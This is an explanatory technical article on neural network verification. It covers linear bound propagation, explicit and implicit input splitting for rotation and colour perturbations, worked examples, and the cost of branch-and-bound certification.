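# Explicit and implicit input splitting in neural network verification: tightness, cost and diminishing returns

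## What does a neural network verifier compute, and what is one certification cycle?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. In a typical case, a user takes an image that a classifier labels correctly, describes a set of altered versions (each pixel slightly brighter or darker, or the whole image rotated by up to ten degrees), and asks whether the label stays the same for all of them. This matters because alterations too small for a person to notice can change the label.

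Neural network verification has had an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the 2026 winning tool, α,β-CROWN, builds on linear bound propagation. This technique bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of its input. When the bounds are too loose to prove anything, a common remedy is to split the input range and either run a separate computation on each part (explicit splitting) or send many parts through one shared computation (implicit splitting).

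### The margin

A classifier scores every class and outputs the one with the highest score. If f_c is the score of the correct class and f_j is the score of a rival, the margin against that rival is f_c − f_j. The network classifies an image correctly exactly when its margin against every rival is positive. It is therefore robust over a set of images exactly when the smallest margin, across all images in the set and all rival classes, is positive. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, pose the problem this way and look for the largest perturbation at which the smallest margin stays positive. The certified radius is the largest perturbation for which a verifier proves this. It can be much smaller than the largest perturbation that is actually harmless.

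For a continuous parameter such as rotation angle, testing a grid of values can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. Suppose someone tests rotations from 0° to 90° in a million equal steps and the network is right every time. The tests include 30° and 30.00009°, but not the infinitely many angles between them. If a test does find an angle at which the network errs, that angle sets an upper limit on the range any valid certificate can cover. Testing every case does work when the set is finite and small. Mohapatra and colleagues did this for shifts by whole pixels, which took less than 1.5 seconds on average for each network they tested.

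Computing the smallest margin exactly is usually impractical. For networks with the common ReLU activation, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in general. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could need several hours for a network with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons. Most practical verifiers start by computing a number guaranteed to lie at or below the smallest margin, which takes less computation. If that number is positive, the proof is complete.

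### Two straight lines in place of a bend

A neural network alternates between affine steps and activation functions. An affine step takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds constants. An activation function acts on each neuron separately; the ReLU, for example, returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Only the activations make verification difficult, because affine steps combine into another affine step.

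Linear relaxation replaces each activation function with two straight lines, one above the function and one below. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this kind of analysis as the basis of state-of-the-art verification. The lines need to be valid only over the values the neuron can take, so the verifier first computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the neuron's value before activation. The interval [l, u] is the pre-activation range.

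If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns x throughout the range. If u is at most 0, it returns 0 throughout. Such a neuron is stable: the function is already a straight line there and the relaxation loses nothing. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, because the bend at zero falls inside its range. The upper line for an unstable neuron joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and has the formula

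u(x − l)/(u − l).

Any straight line that stays above the ReLU over the whole range lies on or above this one throughout that range. Two lines, y = 0 and y = x, bound the ReLU equally well from below. The three lines enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph over this range.

Linear bound propagation keeps a single lower line ax for each neuron, where any slope a from 0 to 1 is valid. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) explains that keeping both lower lines would double the number of combinations with every neuron that enters a sum. That paper's method, DeepPoly, and the CROWN method of Zhang and colleagues both choose between a = 0 and a = 1 by minimizing the area between the upper and lower lines, which gives slope 1 when u is larger than |l| and slope 0 when it is smaller. A later refinement, α-CROWN,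 tunes each slope by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

The replacement is loose at x = 0, where the ReLU is 0 but the upper line is at −lu/(u − l). For a range of [−2, 2], this gap is 1, and it shrinks as the range narrows. Verifiers bound smooth activations such as the sigmoid in the same way, using tangents and chords as the lines.

### One certification cycle, worked by hand

Singh and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each ranging over [−1, 1], two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, and two output scores. They aim to prove that the first score exceeds the second for every input in this range.

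The first layer computes s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂. Both have the pre-activation range [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. For s, the upper line is 0.5s + 1. The two candidate lower lines give equal areas, and the method takes the flat one, which gives 0 ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ 0.5s + 1. The same bounds hold for t, with t in place of s.

The second layer computes p = ReLU(s) + ReLU(t) and q = ReLU(s) − ReLU(t). The verifier needs the ranges of p and q before it can relax these neurons. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, so p lies between 0 and 4. Back-substitution gives a tighter upper bound. It replaces each ReLU by its upper line, giving p ≤ 0.5s + 0.5t + 2, and then writes s and t in terms of the inputs. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving p ≤ x₁ + 2. The verifier then substitutes the worst case, x₁ = 1, and obtains p ≤ 3. This last step is called concretisation, and it turns a linear bound into a number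 by taking the worst case over the allowed inputs. If the verifier concretised before writing s and t in terms of the inputs, it would lose the fact that both depend on the same two inputs.

The same method gives q the range [−2, 2]. The range of p is [0, 3], so its neuron is stable and passes p through unchanged. The neuron for q is unstable and gets its own bounding lines.

The output scores are y₁ = p + ReLU(q) + 1 and y₂ = ReLU(q). Bounded separately, y₁ lies in [1, 5.5] and y₂ in [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, so comparing them proves nothing. The verifier instead treats the margin y₁ − y₂ as one more neuron and substitutes backwards from there. ReLU(q) drops out, the margin equals p + 1, and its bounds are 1 and 4. The lower bound is positive, which completes the proof. (The true maximum of the margin is 3, so the upper bound is loose, but the proof does not use it.)

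The same method works for larger networks, with more terms to track. To bound a margin from below, the verifier substitutes the lower line for each neuron that has a positive coefficient and the upper line for each neuron that has a negative one, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. Concretisation then has a closed form. If the input is a single parameter θ within ε of θ₀, and the final lower bound is wθ + b, its smallest value is wθ₀ + b − ε|w|.

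Mohapatra and colleagues call one such pass a certification cycle, meaning a run of the algorithm that uses one shared set of linear relaxations. Within a cycle, each neuron has one pair of lines, which must hold for every input in the input set. If the input set changes, the pre-activation ranges and the lines change too, so the verifier must start again. Finding a certified radius therefore takes many cycles, because CROWN searches by bisection and runs a new cycle for each candidate radius.

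Zhang and colleagues give the running time of a cycle as order m²n³ for a network of m layers with n neurons each. To bound the neurons in layer k, the verifier substitutes back through k layers, and it must compute each layer's ranges before starting on the next. In 2018 their implementation certified a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

### What a failed proof means

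A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. A single certification cycle is sound but incomplete. The lines enclose every output the network can produce and some it cannot, so a negative margin inside the enclosure may belong to one of those impossible outputs.

*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) gives a second example, a small network that is robust on the chosen input set. Plain interval arithmetic is too loose to prove this, because it shows only that the correct score is at least 0.6 and the rival score is at most 1.6. A DeepPoly or CROWN cycle on the same network proves robustness by showing that the margin between the two scores is at least 0.2.

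A verifier should therefore return "unknown" after a failed proof. Under the competition rules, a proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks and can in principle decide every property, but they may still time out. With 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 test properties undecided on networks trained to be provably robust.

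Many verification algorithms are sound only if arithmetic is exact, but the network runs on rounded floating-point numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input very close to the decision boundary can fall on either side of it depending on how the software executes the network. DeepPoly, by contrast, accounts for rounding in its bounds.

### Rotation and hue as an extra first layer

Most verification work lets each pixel vary independently within a small interval. Rotation instead changes all the pixels together through one parameter, the angle, and even a modest turn changes many pixel values by a lot. A change governed by a few meaningful parameters is called a semantic perturbation.

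One could compute the lowest and highest value each pixel takes over the range of angles and give the resulting box of intervals to an ordinary verifier. This is sound because the box contains every rotated image. But the box also contains many images that no rotation produces, such as one with the left half turned by one degree and the right half by five. MetaRoom, a competition benchmark on camera movement, uses such boxes. Each of its 5,376 pixel values has its own interval, and it covers only tiny camera movements, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree.

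Semantify-NN, a system by Mohapatra and colleagues, keeps the single parameter instead. It places a semantic perturbation layer, or SP-layer, in front of the network. This layer computes the altered image g(θ) from the parameter θ and passes it to the original classifier f. The verifier then analyzes one longer network, f(g(θ)), whose only input is θ rather than thousands of pixels. Back-substitution continues past the pixels to θ, so the bounds retain some of the information about how the pixels change together.

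Hue suits this treatment because four ReLUs can exactly reproduce how the red component of a fully saturated colour varies with it. On a colour wheel of length 6, that component stays at its maximum from 0 to 1, falls in a straight line to zero at 2, stays there until 4, and rises back to its maximum at 5. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the average certified hue shift was 0.00316 with the same interval width for every pixel, 0.028 with widths fitted to each pixel, and 0.347, or about 21° of the colour wheel, with the SP-layer. These averages come from 200 test images, each checked against a randomly chosen rival class. A grid search first found errors at an average shift of 1.456, so even with the SP-layer, most of the range below that shift remained uncertified.

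Rotation is much harder. To fill a pixel of the rotated image, the SP-layer computes the point in the original image that the pixel came from and blends the original pixels near that point. An original pixel at distance d from the point gets a weight proportional to max(0, 1 − d), and the layer rescales the weights to sum to one. For most rotation angles, a given original pixel has exactly zero weight in a given output pixel because the point is more than a pixel away. As the angle changes and the point passes near the original pixel, the weight rises to a peak that can reach 1, then falls back to zero. At the edge of a 28-by-28 image, 14 pixels from the centre, the weight is nonzero over a range of at most about 8 degrees.

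Two straight lines fit such a curve poorly. If the range of angles contains the whole bump, the function is zero at both ends, so the lower line can never rise above zero. The upper line must pass at or above the peak. The relaxation then allows any weight from zero to the peak across much of the range, including angles where the true weight is zero. Several original pixels contribute to the same output pixel at different angles, and each weight has its own pair of lines. These lines don't preserve the constraint that the weights sum to one, so the upper bound on a pixel can exceed the brightest value in the image. These errors arise before the classifier's first layer and widen every pre-activation range after it. Mohapatra and colleagues found the resulting bounds very loose even over a range of 2 degrees.

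## Why does a narrower input range give tighter linear bounds?

The bounds for rotation are loose because two straight lines have to enclose a strongly curved function over the whole range of angles. Splitting the range can tighten them because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval, so two lines can enclose it closely. How much a split helps depends on the kind of function and, for the ReLU, on where the range is split. With some widely used verifiers, a split can loosen a bound.

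### A smooth curve and its chord

Suppose a function's second derivative is at most M in absolute value between a and b. The gap between the function and its chord, the straight line joining the ends of its graph, is zero at a and b, and the bounded curvature restricts how large it can get in between. At x, the gap is at most M(x − a)(b − x)/2, and a parabola with second derivative M reaches this limit. The limit is largest at the midpoint, where it equals Mw²/8 for a range of width w = b − a. Halving the width therefore cuts the largest possible gap to a quarter.

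The function x² has second derivative 2 everywhere, so the chord's largest error over a range of width w is exactly w²/4. On [−1, 1] the chord is the flat line y = 1, which errs by 1 at x = 0. After a cut at 0, the chord on the right half is y = x, which errs by at most 0.25, and the left half is its mirror image. The lower bound tightens at the same rate, because the tangent at the midpoint of the range stays below x² and runs parallel to the chord, w²/4 below it.

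Interval bounds replace the function with two constants, its lowest and highest values on the range. The gap between them is roughly the function's slope times the width w, so it shrinks only in proportion to w. For x², splitting [−1, 1] in half doesn't reduce the gap, because the function still ranges from 0 to 1 on each half. The table gives the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds on any part when [−1, 1] is split into equal parts.

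| Parts | Width of each | Gap with constants | Gap with lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.016 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.23 | 0.004 |

Bringing the gap down to 0.01 takes 10 parts with lines and 399 with constants.

Splitting can also change which lines the verifier can use as bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how that verifier bounds the sine. Between −π and 0 the sine curves upwards, so a chord bounds it from above and a tangent from below. Between 0 and π it curves downwards, and the two lines swap roles. Over a range that crosses 0, the sine curves both ways, and the verifier uses tangents for both bounds. Splitting that range at 0 gives two parts that each curve only one way, so the verifier can use a chord for one of the bounds on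 each part.

With two inputs, the gain depends on how many of them the split narrows. For a product xy, where x is at least l₁ and y is at least l₂, one linear lower bound is l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂. Its error is (x − l₁)(y − l₂), which is at most the product of the widths of the two input ranges. Halving one width halves this maximum error, and halving both cuts it to a quarter.

### A corner stays sharp

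The ReLU is straight except for a corner at zero, which stays equally sharp however narrow the range around it, while a smooth curve gets closer to a straight line. On an input range [l, u] that contains zero, the maximum error of the ReLU's upper line is −lu/(u − l). This is 0.5 on [−1, 1], 0.33 on [−1, 0.5] and 0 on [−1, 0]. If both ends of the range move towards zero by the same factor, the error shrinks by that factor, as Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020) note in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*. Halving the range around the corner in this way halves the error, whereas a smooth curve's error would fall to a quarter.

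The position of a cut matters as much as the number of cuts. Cutting [−1, 1] at 0 removes the error entirely, because the ReLU is a straight line on each side. Cutting at 0.5 leaves an error of 0.33 on [−1, 0.5], and repeated halving reduces it to 0.17 and then 0.08, but never to zero. This is because the ReLU's corner at 0 lies two-thirds of the way along [−1, 0.5], and each halving leaves it one-third or two-thirds of the way along the new part that contains it, so no cut ever lands on the corner.

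The quadratic and linear laws both apply to the bump-shaped pixel weights in the rotation layer of Semantify-NN. When the range of angles lies entirely outside the bump, the weight is zero and the relaxation is exact. Within one smooth flank of the bump, the error falls with the square of the range's width. If the range contains the angle where the weight becomes nonzero, the error falls only in proportion to the width, because the curve has a corner there.

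### Through the layers

A narrower input range gives narrower pre-activation ranges after the first affine step. If the input is a single parameter that enters this step directly, halving its range halves the range of every first-layer neuron. Some of the new ranges no longer contain zero, so those neurons become stable and have no relaxation error. Li and colleagues give this as a second reason why splitting helps ReLU networks, in addition to the better fit of the lines.

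The effect compounds in deeper layers. A neuron's computed range there includes both the real variation in its value and the slack that earlier relaxations added. This slack can push the computed range across zero even if the neuron's true values all lie on one side. The verifier then treats a stable neuron as unstable and adds more slack. A narrower input range reduces both the real variation and the slack, so it can keep the computed ranges of such neurons from crossing zero.

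Splitting the range tightens the bounds only if the verifier computes new linear bounds for each part. If it kept its final linear bound for the whole range and evaluated that on each half, the worst result would be the same as before. A linear function of one parameter takes its smallest value at one end of the range, and one of the halves contains that end.

The choice of cut can affect the bound, as in the small network of Singh and colleagues, where s = x₁ + x₂, t = x₁ − x₂ and p = ReLU(s) + ReLU(t), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. A single cycle bounded p by 3, but its true maximum is 2. If the verifier cuts the inputs at x₁ = 0, then s and t each run from −1 to 2 on the right half. The upper lines become 2(s + 1)/3 and 2(t + 1)/3, which add up to 4(x₁ + 1)/3, so p is at most 2.67. On the left half, p is at most 1.33.

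| Cut | Parts | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| x₁ = 0 | 2 | 2.67 |
| x₂ = 0 | 2 | 2.67 |
| s = 0 (one diagonal of the square) | 2 | 3 |
| x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| s = 0 and t = 0 (both diagonals) | 4 | 2 |

Cutting along s = 0 makes one of the two neurons stable but does not tighten the bound. Where s is positive, ReLU(s) equals s exactly, but t still ranges from −2 to 2. The upper bound is then s + 0.5t + 1, and its maximum is still 3, at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1. Cutting along t = 0 as well makes both neurons stable and the bound exact.

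When a network has many inputs, a verifier therefore needs a rule for choosing which one to split. The simplest rule in α,β-CROWN halves the widest input range. Another multiplies the width of each range by the size of that input's coefficient in the final linear bound, and halves the range with the largest product. Li and colleagues often prefer the second rule but say it does not always improve the result.

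A more compute-intensive rule tries splitting each input dimension and keeps the best split. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, use linear bounds to find a set of inputs on which a property provably holds, and split the input region until that set covers a target share of all the inputs on which it holds. Over five tasks, mostly control problems, trying every dimension required 52 parts on average, compared with 91 for always halving the widest. Rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so the only choices are where to cut its range and how finely.

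### When splitting cannot hurt

Anderson and colleagues proved that splitting never loosens the bound for a verifier that keeps all three sides of the triangle around each unstable ReLU as linear constraints. This verifier finds the worst output that satisfies all the constraints by linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Anderson and colleagues define the worst output as the highest value of an unsafe score, which is the margin problem with its sign reversed.

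When an input range is split, the worst of the parts' bounds is a valid bound for the whole range, because the worst input lies in one of the parts and that part's bound holds for it.

Suppose a neuron's range shrinks from [l, u] to [l′, u′] and still contains zero. The triangle that relaxes its ReLU has two lower sides, y = 0 and y = x, which do not depend on the range. The new upper side joins the ReLU's graph at l′ to its graph at u′. The old upper side is on or above the graph at both of these points, so it is on or above the new side everywhere between them. The new triangle therefore lies inside the old one. For each part of a split input range, the solver optimizes over a subset of the values allowed for the whole range, so the resulting bound cannot be looser.

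Anderson and colleagues give the proof for one hidden layer and say that it extends to more. The proof extends as long as each part's pre-activation ranges lie inside those for the whole range, because the triangles then nest in every layer. They also show, again for one hidden layer, that the remaining error is at most a constant times the diameter of the largest part. If the same constant works for all possible parts, the error goes to zero as the parts shrink.

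By this result, splitting the input range cannot loosen the bounds, but it may not tighten them either, as with the cut along s = 0 above.

### When it can

In DeepPoly and CROWN, a narrower input range is not guaranteed to give tighter linear bounds. Both methods keep only one of the triangle's two lower sides. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, explains that this lets them avoid solving a linear program. They use y = 0 as the lower line if u < −l and y = x if u > −l, so narrowing the range can change the line, and the new line can lie below the old one.

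For a single ReLU on [−1, 0.9], the rule picks the line y = 0 because 0.9 is less than 1, and the lower bound is 0, which is exact. If the range is split at −0.8, the ReLU is zero on [−1, −0.8] and the bound there is still exact. On [−0.8, 0.9], the upper end is farther from zero than the lower end, so the rule switches to y = x and the lower bound drops to −0.8. If the margin were ReLU(x) + 0.5, the verifier would prove it positive on the whole range but not on [−0.8, 0.9]. Splitting at the midpoint, −0.05, also loosens the bound, but only from 0 to −0.05.

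The rule switches because it minimizes the area between the upper and lower lines. On [−0.8, 0.9], that area is 0.68 with y = x and 0.77 with y = 0. Area measures something like the average error over the range, but a proof depends on the worst point. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes CROWN as a greedy algorithm for the linear program, because it chooses one lower line per neuron instead of searching over all the constraints together. CROWN's bound is never tighter than the linear program's on the same ranges, and the gap between the two bounds can grow when a range shrinks.

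A minor change in input bounds can cause a large change in DeepPoly's output bounds, a related problem that *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) traces to the same rule. The lower bound jumps at u = −l, from 0 for the input range [−1, 0.99] to −1 for [−1, 1.01].

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska state that splitting a region never shrinks the set of inputs on which their method proves the property. They assume in their proof that a narrower pre-activation range always gives tighter upper and lower lines. This is true of the upper line. It is also true of the lower line if the neuron becomes stable or the line's slope stays fixed, but not necessarily if a rule switches the slope, as the example on [−1, 0.9] shows. They warn that the guarantee fails once the verifier optimizes the slopes, partly because a gradient step need not improve its objective.

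A verifier can avoid this loss by keeping the old bound, which still holds on each part, and reporting whichever bound is better. Optimizing the slope, as α-CROWN does, also helps. In the example, a slope of a gives a lower bound of −0.8a, so optimization would push the slope towards 0 and recover the exact bound. A search that splits only after a failed proof can't lose a proof by splitting, although a part may get a worse bound than the range it came from and need further splits. With enough splits the loss disappears anyway, because the lower line's error is at most the smaller of u and −l, which is never more than half the width of the range.

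### How many parts an exact bound needs

For a network with one hidden layer, splitting the input set into finitely many parts can remove the error completely. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) cuts the input set wherever a neuron's pre-activation value is zero. Every neuron is then stable within each part, so each triangle reduces to the ReLU's graph and the linear program gives the true answer. The two diagonals in the example above form a partition of this kind. Such a partition has up to 2ⁿ parts for n neurons, so 20 neurons can give more than a million.

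A single parameter needs far fewer parts if it enters the first layer linearly. Each first-layer neuron's pre-activation value then changes sign at most once as the parameter increases, so at most n cuts, which make n + 1 parts, keep the signs of all n neurons fixed within each part. In rotation, pixel values are curved functions of the angle, so linear bounds on them have an error that narrower parts reduce but never remove.

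Since 2ⁿ parts are usually too many, one might cut along only a few neurons. Anderson and colleagues proved that choosing the neurons that give the tightest linear-programming bound is NP-hard. A fast way to choose them would also solve the known hard problem of picking a given number of sets from a collection so that their union is as small as possible. The uncut neurons correspond to the chosen sets, since each keeps its triangle and the aim is to leave as little relaxation as possible.

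Their practical rule minimizes an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself. To compute the bound, they multiply −lu/(u − l) for each neuron by the neuron's weight in the unsafe score and add up the results, leaving out neurons with negative weights. The rule splits on the neuron with the largest term, which takes time proportional to the number of neurons. They derive the bound by assuming that the true and relaxed networks have the same worst-case input, and they expect this to be roughly true in practice.

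The 2020 paper tested the rule on a network that classifies iris flowers from four measurements, with one layer of three ReLUs. Without a split, the linear program certified none of the ten flowers. One split along the neuron that the rule picked certified all ten. A split along either of the other two neurons certified none, and for one of them the bound was the same as with no split.

Lowering the limit on the error does not necessarily lower the error itself, though. In the example with s and t, both neurons have a term of 1, so the rule would cut along one of them. The cut halves the limit from 2 to 1, but the actual error stays at 1.

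For deeper networks, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) compares verifiers by partition complexity, the largest number of subproblems that a method must solve to get exact bounds for a given network and input set. An activation pattern records which neurons are active at a given input. With DeepPoly as the bounding method, the partition complexity equals the number of activation patterns that occur in the input set. No method that relaxes each neuron separately has a lower partition complexity. Methods that relax several neurons jointly never need more subproblems than there are patterns, and on some networks they need exponentially fewer.

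These are worst-case counts. For example, a single ReLU on [−1, 1] has two activation patterns, but its triangle relaxation gives the exact output range, [0, 1], without any splitting.

Interval bounds can need infinitely many parts to become exact. Mao and colleagues show this with the network x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, so its true maximum is 1. However finely the square of inputs is split, some part contains a small box that reaches the corner where both inputs are 1. If x₁ ranges from 1 − w to 1 in this box, interval arithmetic bounds x₂ − x₁ by w and the output by 1 + w. This bound is too high because it uses the highest value of x₁ in the first term and the lowest in the second, though x₁ cannot take both values at once. The excess w shrinks with the box but never reaches zero.

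DeepPoly needs only two parts here, one for each pattern, if the cut follows the diagonal x₁ = x₂. With square parts of side w, its bound at the corner is 1 + w/2, which never becomes exact either.

Most proofs do not need an exact bound. To prove that this network's output is at most 1.1, a grid of 25 squares is enough with DeepPoly, while interval bounds need 100. The number of parts needed depends on how far the true output is from the limit being proved and on how wide the input range is. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska tested a network that balances a pole on a cart. When they widened the range of one input, the pole's angular velocity, from 1 to 1.5 to 2 units, they needed 8, 17 and 32 parts to cover at least three-quarters of the inputs that satisfy the property. On a larger network that steers one aircraft into formation with another, widening one input's range from 0.4 to 0.6 raised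 the count from 61 parts to 1,002, and those 1,002 parts still covered only 58% of the inputs that satisfy the property.

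## What does explicit splitting cost, and what has made it cheaper?

Explicit splitting, which runs a separate certification cycle on each part of the input range, is sound because the smallest margin over the whole range equals the smallest of the parts' own minimum margins. For a range made of two parts, I₁ and I₂,

min over I₁ ∪ I₂ = the smaller of (min over I₁) and (min over I₂).

Mohapatra and colleagues base explicit splitting in Semantify-NN on this identity. A verifier has only a lower bound on each part's minimum, but if all the lower bounds are positive, so are all the minima, and the label stays the same over the whole range. The parts may overlap, but they must not leave a gap, because the proof would not cover the inputs inside it.

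With S parts, the verifier runs S cycles, so computation grows in proportion to S, and every cycle must succeed. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) rotated handwritten digits by up to 40 degrees in either direction and split this range into 200 parts. Their verifier proved 82% of the parts but only 15% of the images, because an image counts only if all 200 parts pass. The failures must have clustered in certain images, since practically no image would have passed if they had fallen at random. A certified radius must also extend unbroken from the original image, so parts beyond the first failure add nothing to it.

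### Few parameters or many pixels

If an image change has k parameters and the verifier cuts the range of each into S intervals, the grid has S^k parts. With 100 intervals per parameter, that is 100 parts for one parameter, 10,000 for two and a million for three. Semantic perturbations usually have few parameters. Rotation, hue, saturation and lightness each have one, and a combined change of brightness and contrast has two.

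Explicit splitting is much less practical when pixels vary independently. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, and halving every pixel's interval once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ parts, a number with 237 digits. Halving only a few intervals barely tightens the bound. When the verifier concretises its final bound, it subtracts one term for each pixel, equal to the half-width of that pixel's interval times the absolute value of its coefficient. Halving one pixel's interval halves only one of those 784 terms. Halving 20 intervals produces more than a million parts, and in each part the other 764 pixels still vary over their full intervals.

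For such problems, verifiers split unstable ReLU neurons instead, creating one subproblem in which the neuron's input is at least zero and another in which it is at most zero. This removes the neuron's relaxation error, however many pixels feed into it. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports that rules for choosing which input to split work well on small problems. With many inputs, the rules take a lot of compute or, on convolutional networks, become ineffective. Bunel and colleagues therefore designed a rule for choosing neurons that needs little compute.

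When neuron splitting fixes one neuron, the possible ranges of the others change, but recomputing them is slow. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing implementations usually compute the ranges of hidden neurons once, at the start, and spend their later effort on the final layer. Splitting the input, by contrast, narrows the allowed inputs for every neuron at once. Neuron splitting also cannot remove the error in Semantify-NN's rotation layer, because the pixel weights there are curved functions of the angle. For a change with one to three parameters, splitting the parameters is the natural choice.

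### Colour needs few parts, rotation needs thousands

The number of parts a proof needs depends on the shape of the function that turns the parameter into pixel values. Mohapatra and colleagues tested explicit splitting on three colour changes. The table gives average results for two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. Hue is measured around a colour wheel of length 6, while saturation and lightness range from 0 to 1. The last column gives the limit set by a grid search, which is the average change at which the search first found an error.

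| Change | Network | Certified, no splitting | Certified, explicit splitting | Error found at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | CIFAR-10, six layers | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Hue | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
| Hue | GTSRB, four layers | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation | CIFAR-10, six layers | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Saturation | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
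| Saturation | GTSRB, four layers | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | CIFAR-10, six layers | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| Lightness | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Lightness | GTSRB, four layers | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

In eight of the nine rows, splitting brings the certified change to at least 90% of the limit. The exception is hue on the six-layer network, at 67%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the grid search, which can miss errors at smaller changes and so overestimate the limit. The gains range from fivefold, for lightness on the six-layer network, to 14%, for saturation on the traffic signs, where the certificate without splitting was already close to the limit.

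Mohapatra and colleagues say a few parts were enough for these results but don't give a number. They say the remaining gaps are small because the colour changes are fairly linear. As saturation changes, each colour component of a pixel changes linearly until the saturation reaches 0 or 1. Lightness adds one corner, where the slope changes, halfway along its scale, and hue adds several around the colour wheel. A part that contains no corner for a given pixel has no relaxation error at that pixel, and only the classifier's own activations still need splitting.

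Rotation has no such straight stretches where the pixel weights are nonzero. To get good results on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues would have needed about 40,000 explicit parts, which they judged infeasible. At one second per cycle, 40,000 cycles would take about 11 hours for a single image. They devised implicit splitting to avoid this computation. Other researchers have made explicit splitting faster by running fewer cycles, speeding up each one or running many at the same time.

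### Splitting only where a proof fails

A grid of equal parts wastes computation wherever the property is easy to prove. Branch and bound avoids this by starting with the whole range and splitting only the parts where the proof fails. In Bunel and colleagues' version, the algorithm keeps a list of open subproblems and repeatedly takes one, splits it, and computes a lower and an upper bound on the smallest margin in each piece. To prove robustness, it can drop a piece as soon as the lower bound is above zero, without finding the exact minimum. An input with a negative margin is a counterexample and ends the search.

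Suppose the proof needs parts of width 1 near one end of a range of length 64, but much wider parts suffice elsewhere. An even grid takes 64 cycles, while repeated halving takes 13. The cycle on the whole range fails, then at each of the next five levels one half passes and the other fails, and finally both halves of width 1 pass. If the whole range needs parts of width 1, halving takes 127 cycles, because 63 cycles on wider parts fail along the way. Branch and bound therefore takes at most about twice as many cycles as the even grid, and often far fewer.

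Some problems don't need splitting at all. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, collected 680 queries that arose while they trained a network to certify the safety of a spacecraft docking controller. Their verifier ran each query for five seconds and split the widest input range in half only if time ran out. It settled 189 queries without a split. On the others, each further split raised the time limit by half, so the verifier spent little time on wide ranges and more on narrow ones.

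α,β-CROWN also uses branch and bound for problems with few inputs. It runs linear bound propagation on a batch of boxes, drops those on which the proof succeeds, and splits each of the others along one input. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it still went through 142 million boxes to prove 40 properties in lsnc, a benchmark on the stability of neural controllers.

### Discarding what a failed cycle has proved

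A failed cycle can still prove the property on some of the inputs. For example, if a cycle on angles from 0 to 1 degree ends with the lower bound 0.6 − θ on the margin, the proof fails because the bound falls to −0.4 at 1 degree. But the bound is positive for every angle below 0.6, so only the angles from 0.6 to 1 remain open. Ordinary halving would run another cycle on the range from 0 to 0.5, where the property is already proved.

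Zhou and colleagues extend this idea to several inputs and call it clipping. With two inputs, the final bound is positive on one side of a straight line, so the open region is the rest of the box. Relaxed clipping replaces the box with the smallest box that contains the open region, using a formula to compute each side of the new box. If the inputs range over the unit square and the bound is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, the new box runs from 0 to 0.5 in each direction, which removes three-quarters of the square.

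If the bound is x₁ + x₂ − 1.2, relaxed clipping cannot shrink the square, because the open region touches all four sides. Splitting the square at x₁ = 0.5 first allows clipping to shrink the right half, where x₁ is at least 0.5 and the open region therefore has x₂ at most 0.7. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues split a part before they clip it, and use the original part's bound for both halves.

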